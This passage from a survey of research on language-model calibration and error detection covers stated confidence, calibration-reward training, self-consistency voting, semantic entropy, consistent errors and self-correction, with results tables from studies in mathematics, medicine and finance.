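Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 scored worse at low reasoning effort than at standard or high. Newer models did not always score better. One exception was Flash-Lite, which was among Google's most recent models.

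The benchmark is small, and its categories differ greatly in difficulty. A model can score well by being sure about arithmetic and unsure about questions about kiosks, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either category. The human result comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it does not show that the best models match people in general.

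### Unanswerable questions about finance

*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,000 financial questions that were impossible to answer because the relevant numbers had been removed from the documents supplied with them. The models had to reply with a number or "None", which was always the correct answer, and label their reply "certain" or "uncertain".

The models invented a number for between 18% and 39% of the questions. Selected results, as shares of all questions, were:

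| Model | Invented a number, "certain" | Invented a number, "uncertain" | Declined, "certain" | Declined, "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 1% | 38% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 0.5% | 66% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 3% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 0.1% | 67% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 1% | 41% | 21% |
| Fin-R1 (finance model) | 29% | under 0.1% | 7% | 64% |

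Hu and colleagues observe that models tended to decline to answer when they were uncertain, so most of the numbers they invented were labelled "certain": 96% for GPT-4.1 and at least 79% for every model tested. A user who discarded the answers marked "uncertain" would have removed few of the invented numbers. The three models specially trained in finance still invented numbers for 25% to 31% of the questions.

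All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Every question was unanswerable, so the test cannot show whether a model that declined often would have declined answerable questions too.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), rewarding reasoning models only for correct final answers can worsen their calibration even as accuracy improves, because a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model was cautious or confident.

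Wang and colleagues studied the stated confidence of three small open-weight models on mathematics problems. Stated confidence was below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers and mostly clustered at a few high values, even when the answers were wrong.

A natural remedy is to include confidence in the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one such method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from a group at MIT. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, then

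reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A right answer at 100% confidence gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer at 100% gets −1, and a wrong answer at 0% gets 0. If the model has a probability *q* of being right and gives *q* as its confidence, its expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². The expected reward is therefore higher when the stated confidence matches *q* and when the model is right more often.

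Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written in a different form, on questions that require factual reasoning. Training reduced calibration error from 38 points to 5 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

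Much of this gain came from lower confidence. A model with 35.8% accuracy that always stated 36% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.23, so this alone could have produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The rest came from the trained model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five methods that reward calibration, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. Most of the methods train reasoning and confidence together, while ReDoubt trains confidence after the rest of the training.

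| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 | 0.73 | 52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
| ReDoubt | 17 | 0.81 | 24 | 0.70 |
| CoCA | 20 | 0.81 | 24 | 0.67 |
| DCPO | 12 | 0.78 | 32 | 0.68 |
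| C3RL | 28 | 0.68 | 48 | 0.62 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

The benefit carried over only partly outside mathematics. There, the model trained with RLCR still had an average error of 31 points and ranked answers only slightly better than the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the confidence values the model tends to state before reward training, which can reinforce only the values that the model states during training. If a model nearly always writes "95%", it seldom writes "30%", so it rarely learns that the lower figure would have earned more reward. They prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

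Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage before the reward training. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers assign each answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a right answer gets 70% and a wrong one 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and copies the reasoning only from right answers. CalibSFT lowered the calibration error of all five methods, to between 17 and 19 points on the other subjects.

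*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that the real obstacle is making the model write its confidence as text, and proposes training a direct numerical readout instead. All these methods, like probes of a model's activations, need many questions with known answers. Even the best result outside mathematics leaves a typical gap of 17 points between stated confidence and accuracy, so answers given with 90% confidence could be right only 73% of the time.

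### What a stated "90% sure" is worth

Answers given with similar confidence can differ in accuracy from one model to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of at least 90% for 97 answers, and 95% of those were right. Only 69% of its other 26 answers were right, so its lower confidence did help identify answers that were more likely to be wrong.

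The exact numbers are uncertain because the sample is small and the automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be less overconfident than it appears. Even so, its confidence varies so little that a user has almost no way to tell which of its answers to check.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a task about guessing an author's age. The stated confidence of five out of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether they were right. Average confidence differed so much between the models that it was easier to infer from a confidence score which model had answered than whether the answer was correct. This was a single unusual task, and the result may not extend to factual questions.

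A model's confidence can be badly inflated and still help rank problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, which is an imprecise estimate with only nine successes, but a mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first.

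Someone asking about a pension usually needs more than a ranking, because the decision depends on the actual probability that the answer is right. If a right answer saves $100 and a wrong one costs $900, as in the earlier example, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. At the accuracy Sánchez measured, acting on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would lose an average of about $71 each, despite its 98% confidence. Acting on the answers in which Fable 5 had at least 90% confidence would gain an average of about $48 each. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among many others, Fable 5's accuracy at that confidence level fell to 89%, and acting on those answers would lose an average of about $11 each.

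A model's claim to be "90% sure" can therefore be treated as a probability only if somebody has checked that model's record on similar questions under similar conditions. A company could do this, but few individuals could. Without such a record, a low figure is a good reason to check the answer or ask someone else, but a high one does not justify skipping the check.

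## Experiments that sample a model many times and look for agreement

A user can ask a model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and judge the answer by whether the responses agree rather than by the model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with two samples, and three well-known methods use more. All of them assume that a model's answers vary when it does not know the right one, and researchers have since tested that assumption in science, mathematics, medicine and finance.

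### Voting, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a way to get more right answers, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user prompts a model to write out its reasoning, samples many responses, and takes the most common final answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

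With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, which requires less calculation, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The researchers noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using this share to estimate the model's uncertainty.

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to longer text. Their method samples 20 more responses to the same request and checks each sentence of the original response against each of them. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no. The average is the sentence's hallucination score, so a sentence that 18 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.9.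 The researchers tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators had found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these errors considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

The third method, semantic entropy, comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, if *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, then

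semantic entropy = −Σ_c *p*_c ln *p*_c

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and about 2.3 if they all differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for identifying wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

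Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. The researchers say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

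### Why it matters whether errors coincide

Suppose a model answers a question about this year's retirement contribution limit eight times and is right twice, an accuracy of 25%. If the six wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins the vote, with two votes to one for each of the others. If all six give last year's limit, the wrong answer wins 6 to 2.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this difference with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same:

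collision index = Σ_a *n*_a(*n*_a − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to a question and *n*_a is the number that give one particular wrong answer, *a*. The table applies it to the example:

| The six wrong answers | Result of the vote | Collision index | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | Right answer wins, 2 to 1 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Four the same, two others | Wrong answer wins, 4 to 2 | 0.4 | 1.21 |
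| All the same | Wrong answer wins, 6 to 2 | 1 | 0.56 |

The last row has the lowest semantic entropy, so its answers would look the most reliable of the three sets, even though the vote produces the wrong answer.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting among more samples makes the result less likely to be right. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A vote among 64 samples would be right only about 3% of the time.

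*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared taking one sample with a vote among 64 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses. Both models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a stronger model should lose on fewer questions.

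### How often models repeat their errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested error-detection methods on what they call self-consistent errors. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 random samples, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They then measured how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors.

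For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. Across four models and two question sets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some of this drop was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for agreement among the model's answers, and agreement lowers semantic entropy, which is meant to indicate that an answer is reliable.

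Methods that do not use agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. The score of a probe of Llama's activations, trained on a different question set, fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling cannot catch.

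*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how closely agreement tracks correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question, producing 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Agreement therefore gave some information about correctness, but not much.

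The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of those. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

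The 48% figure is uncertain. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used or when. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did and were no more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness. Some of GPQA's official answers may also be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they were.

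Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. A model that tends to pick a certain position on the list can give the same answer repeatedly even when it has no information about the subject.

Agreement still helped save money, because a program that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed 60% fewer samples, on average, to reach the same error rate.

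### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training data, size and post-training, so comparing the two kinds doesn't show how reasoning itself affects errors. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open-weight model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, along with four other models. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 questions eight times, which gave 74,944 samples in total.

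The table shows the average collision index for Qwen3. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers, while GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
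| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning turned on. If reasoning had no effect, the probability of all ten results going in this direction would be 1 in 1,024, although the comparisons are not fully independent because they share models. Several of the individual differences are too imprecise to be conclusive on their own, especially in mathematics, where the reasoning mode made few errors.

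Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the questions they still got wrong may have been harder ones with an especially plausible wrong answer. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One comparison had too few such questions to use. In all nine others, the collision index was still higher with reasoning, and the typical increase was 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original analysis.

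More frequent collisions should make voting less effective, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which a vote is at risk. A vote is at risk mainly when fewer than half the samples are right, because a right answer with a majority always wins. The share of questions in this "danger zone" averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. Both figures include questions on which all eight samples were wrong, where no vote could pick the right answer, so the share that a vote could decide is smaller in both modes.

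On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one closed about a quarter of the gap between starting accuracy and 100%, both in the four reasoning models and in the four others. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points in the reasoning models and 3.5 points in the others, but the reasoning models were already about 96% accurate and had less room to improve.

When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the right answer won the vote on 9.8% of questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is what one would expect from the higher collision index, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

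Althoubi also tested whether the vote improved when samples were weighted by confidence signals such as token probabilities, response length and the model's own judgement of its answer. None of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five question sets beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five appeared to beat it at the usual 5% significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

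In the 8B model, a high probability for the tokens of the final answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. This may be because the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer by that stage, so the probability measures that commitment rather than the chance that the answer is right.

Agreement remained a fairly good signal. For the 8B model with reasoning, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other four sets combined, compared with 0.95 and 0.87 without reasoning. These results come from open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and only eight samples per question, so the size of each effect may differ in larger commercial models.

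### Unanimous answers about medicine and finance

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined unanimous answers to multiple-choice medical questions, using a system that samples eight answers from Qwen3-8B. On three standard question sets, the first eight answers were unanimous for 55% to 59% of the questions, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth set, with expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

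The researchers then tried to overturn the unanimous answers on the three standard sets. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its answer, retrieved medical documents with those queries, and sampled eight new answers with the documents in the context. The majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the original answer was wrong and in 3% to 6% of cases where it was right.

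Further tests on one set, MedQA, suggest that the content of the documents caused the changes. Telling the model to challenge its answer, without giving it any documents, overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers. Irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong answers. Giving the model counter-evidence without telling it to challenge its answer overturned 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

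A changed answer is weak evidence that the original was wrong. Of the 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong and 646 were right. The test overturned about 12 of the wrong answers and about 23 of the right ones, leaving about 88 errors in place. It is therefore best used to pick out answers for a clinician to check. When the researchers combined it with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%, compared with 13% for all of them. All the models in the study have about 8 billion parameters, and the method has not been tested on free-text questions.

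Newer and larger models show a similar pattern in finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, researchers at the investment company Vanguard, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from two professional qualifications and on calculations from financial tables. They varied each question in up to ten ways, rather than only repeating it. The variations included rewording the question, translating it, reordering the options and adding irrelevant details. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

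The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 tests. In 60% of those errors, the consistency score was at least 0.8, a common cut-off for accepting an answer. In most of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. On the calculation questions, which were the closest to what a saver might ask, 83% of the errors were this consistent.

The same data show that inconsistency is a useful warning:

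| Consistency score | Tests | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Discarding the inconsistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third while removing only a tenth of the answers. But most of the errors would remain, and raising the cut-off would remove few of them, because most of the consistent errors had a consistency score at or near 1.

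### Unstable guesses and stable errors

Samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used separate runs on the same question to estimate how likely a model was to give each wrong answer. They then simulated independent samples from those probabilities. In five open-weight models, the simulations reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, they reproduced 81–93% of it on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In most cases, the samples agreed because the model consistently favored one wrong answer, and drawing more samples only measures that tendency more precisely.

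Agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is right when the answers are not independent. Some programs save time by repeatedly interrupting a reasoning model to ask for its current answer and stopping when the answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) found that the first answer a small reasoning model gave three times in a row was right only 51% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 91% when the model finished its reasoning. The early answers agreed because they came from the same unfinished line of reasoning.

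Repeated sampling is good at catching unstable guesses, such as the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. It should also catch guesses at many other facts that appear once or never in the training text. But a vote would not have corrected the model's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because all ten of its answers were wrong.

Outdated facts probably produce stable errors too, although none of these experiments tested them separately. If most of the training text gives an old contribution limit, eight matching answers may show only that the model learned the old figure well. The model could also give the same unsuitable advice every time if each sample lacks the same information about the person asking.

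Asking a different model is a partial remedy. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe of a second model's activations also improved detection of such errors, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Other results are less encouraging because they show different models making the same mistakes. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 multiple-choice questions they both got wrong (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors on the finance questions as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap must come from the same questions being hard for both models, not from shared misconceptions.

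These findings are compatible because two models may rarely make the same errors overall but still tend to choose the same wrong answer when both fail. A second model is more likely to expose an error that only the first makes than one that both learned from similar web pages, such as giving last year's contribution limit as the current one.

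## Experiments that ask a model to check or correct its own answer

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time, but asking the model to check its answer might. Users do this when they type "Are you sure?", and researchers have developed longer procedures based on the same idea. In self-verification, a model judges whether its answer is right, while in self-correction it revises the answer. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic if the model gets no new information, such as a search result or a calculator's output.

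Asking a model to check its own answer assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretrained models has a similar premise, but it does not show that a model can recognise the errors it has just made.

### Procedures for a second look

When a user types "Are you sure?", the model predicts a new reply from the original question, its first answer and the challenge. The challenge contains no evidence about the answer, but it may still work as a hint that the answer was wrong, since people rarely question answers they believe.

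Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write a critique of its answer, then use the critique to write a new answer. The model can repeat this cycle several times. Chain-of-Verification, from Dhuliawala and colleagues, has the model list questions that would test the facts in its draft and answer each one separately. In some versions, the model cannot see the draft or copy from it when answering. For example, if a draft listed five funds with annual fees below 0.2%, the model would write and answer a question about each fund's fee, then remove any fund for which the answer was 0.2% or higher.

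A model can also explain an error fluently without being any better at avoiding it. In the author-age task from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the models explained their guesses after learning the right answers. One model blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence of the six models when guessing without background information. The study used only three texts and did not test revision, but its results are a reason not to take a convincing apology as a sign that the next answer will be better.

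### Early results and the use of correct answers

Early papers on self-correction reported improvements in arithmetic, programming and question answering. Huang, Chen and colleagues disputed these findings in their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on arithmetic, commonsense and trivia questions and found that intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback, did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

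Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced much of the disagreement about self-correction to the design of the experiments. Some studies used the correct answers as feedback to determine when the model was wrong and when it should stop revising. This method is impractical because someone who already had the correct answer would not need the model.

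If an experiment stops asking for revisions once the model gives the correct answer, even useless revision will look effective. On a question with four options, a program that guessed at random and picked an untried option after each error would always be right by the fourth attempt. Answers that were right at the start are also never revised, so the experiment cannot detect how often revision would make a right answer wrong.

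A less obvious flaw is starting from a weak first answer. Some studies used poor prompts for the first answer, so the later improvement may show only that the first prompt was bad. Others let the model search the web when correcting its answer but not when writing it. Kamoi and colleagues point out that such a test can show that the whole system works well, but not that correction improves on the best first answer the model could have given.

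With these studies set aside, the survey found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself through prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks such as listing several items, where the model can check each part of its answer separately, as in Chain-of-Verification. The survey also found that self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback or large-scale training for the task. It mainly covers work up to May 2024, before reasoning models became common.

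### Recovery and harm

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes the effect of revision with two rates. Recovery is the share of wrong answers that become right, and harm is the share of right answers that become wrong. The change in accuracy is then

change = (1 − accuracy) × recovery − accuracy × harm

where "accuracy" means accuracy before revision. This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any method. Suppose revision has a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 5%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 percentage points. One that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points, because 0.1 × 30 is only 3 and 0.9 × 5 is 4.5. With these rates, revision stops helping at an accuracy of about 86%.

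The identity also shows how much the early experiments gained from using correct answers. If harm were zero, the model that starts at 90% would gain 3 points instead of losing 1.5.

Zhang measured both rates in 29 open-weight models on three question sets. GSM8K has arithmetic problems, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlations. The models revised their answers without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

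The results below include large gains with considerable harm and a loss despite many recoveries:

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Recovery | Harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

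Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. It corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller Llama and spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones, but it started with far fewer wrong answers and far more right ones.

The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage contradicted it lowered accuracy the least. Instructions that pushed the models harder to switch led them to replace correct answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. Telling a chatbot that its answer looks wrong may therefore reduce its accuracy more than asking it to check.

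Zhang also tried to predict when revision would help. A small program used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a second one. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, this raised accuracy from 81% to 86%, whereas revising every answer lowered it to 72%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, while using the program produced no gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every program was tested on questions outside its training data.

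Zhang could check individual answers for only two of the 82 settings, both on GSM8K, and in one of them the reasoning often hit a length limit before it finished. The study included no commercial frontier models. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B began at 17% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-7B at 22%, but *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% and 90% for the same models on GSM8K questions. Zhang's models may have lacked room to finish their working or given answers in a form the scoring program could not read. If so, part of Llama's 25-point gain came from a second chance to produce a readable answer, not from finding mistakes.

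### CorrectBench

Tie and colleagues introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and programming questions. The table gives selected results, averaged over several models. The first row shows accuracy without correction, and the other rows show the change in percentage points. In Reflexion, the model writes notes on its failed attempts. HotpotQA contains trivia questions that require several facts.

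| | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Self-Refine | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +4.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 | −16.1 | −11.2 |
| Reflexion with tools | +8.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +2.3 | +7.2 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can substantially improve accuracy, especially on complex tasks. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but there is reason to be cautious about the largest gains. Before correction, the models averaged only 18.6% on GPQA, where guessing would normally score about 25%, so the second pass may have fixed the form of some answers as well as their content, as in Zhang's study. The paper also gives two figures for the gain from Chain-of-Verification on GPQA, 23.2 points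 in the text and 18.9 in the table.

On GSM8K, asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering, with no correction, raised accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification. The gains from those two methods may therefore come from the written reasoning rather than the correction. Kamoi and colleagues had warned that studies of self-correction often leave out comparisons with strong alternatives such as this one or a vote over several samples.

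Tie and colleagues also measured recovery and harm for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chain-of-Verification corrected 41% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong, which they describe as effective correction with little misjudgement. Applying Zhang's identity to the model's original accuracy on each question set gives a less favourable result. The rates imply a gain of about 19 points on GPQA, where Claude began at 32%, but only 0.2 points on HotpotQA, where it began at 88%, although the method corrected more than half of the wrong answers there.

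Methods that use external sources did better. RARR, which searches the web for evidence and edits the answer to fit, corrected 47% of Claude's errors and made 4.5% of its correct answers wrong. Reflexion lowered accuracy on most tasks when used without tools, but raised it when used with them. Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion was designed for use with tools, so the comparison is better evidence about that method than about intrinsic correction in general.

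Models that already reason at length took longer to answer with most of the methods and gained little from them. The gains were small partly because these models are more accurate and have fewer errors to correct. Another possible reason is that their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found this in stronger models, which corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did.

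### Finding the first wrong step

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and produce a better one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately in eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics, science and common sense.

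The Thought-ICS method has the model write its reasoning one complete step at a time. If the answer fails a check, the model identifies the first faulty step. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. In a loan calculation, for example, the model could keep the correct monthly interest rate and redo only the steps after it.

When the researchers used the known answers to tell the models which solutions were wrong, the method produced what they call a self-correction lift of 15–31%. It corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure applied to ordinary, unstructured reasoning. Models were on average 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they restarted before the first mistake as when they restarted after it.

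The researchers had no definitive record of where each mistake began, so they used the judgement of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases. The comparison between structured and ordinary reasoning is therefore more reliable than the exact rate at which the tested models found their own errors.

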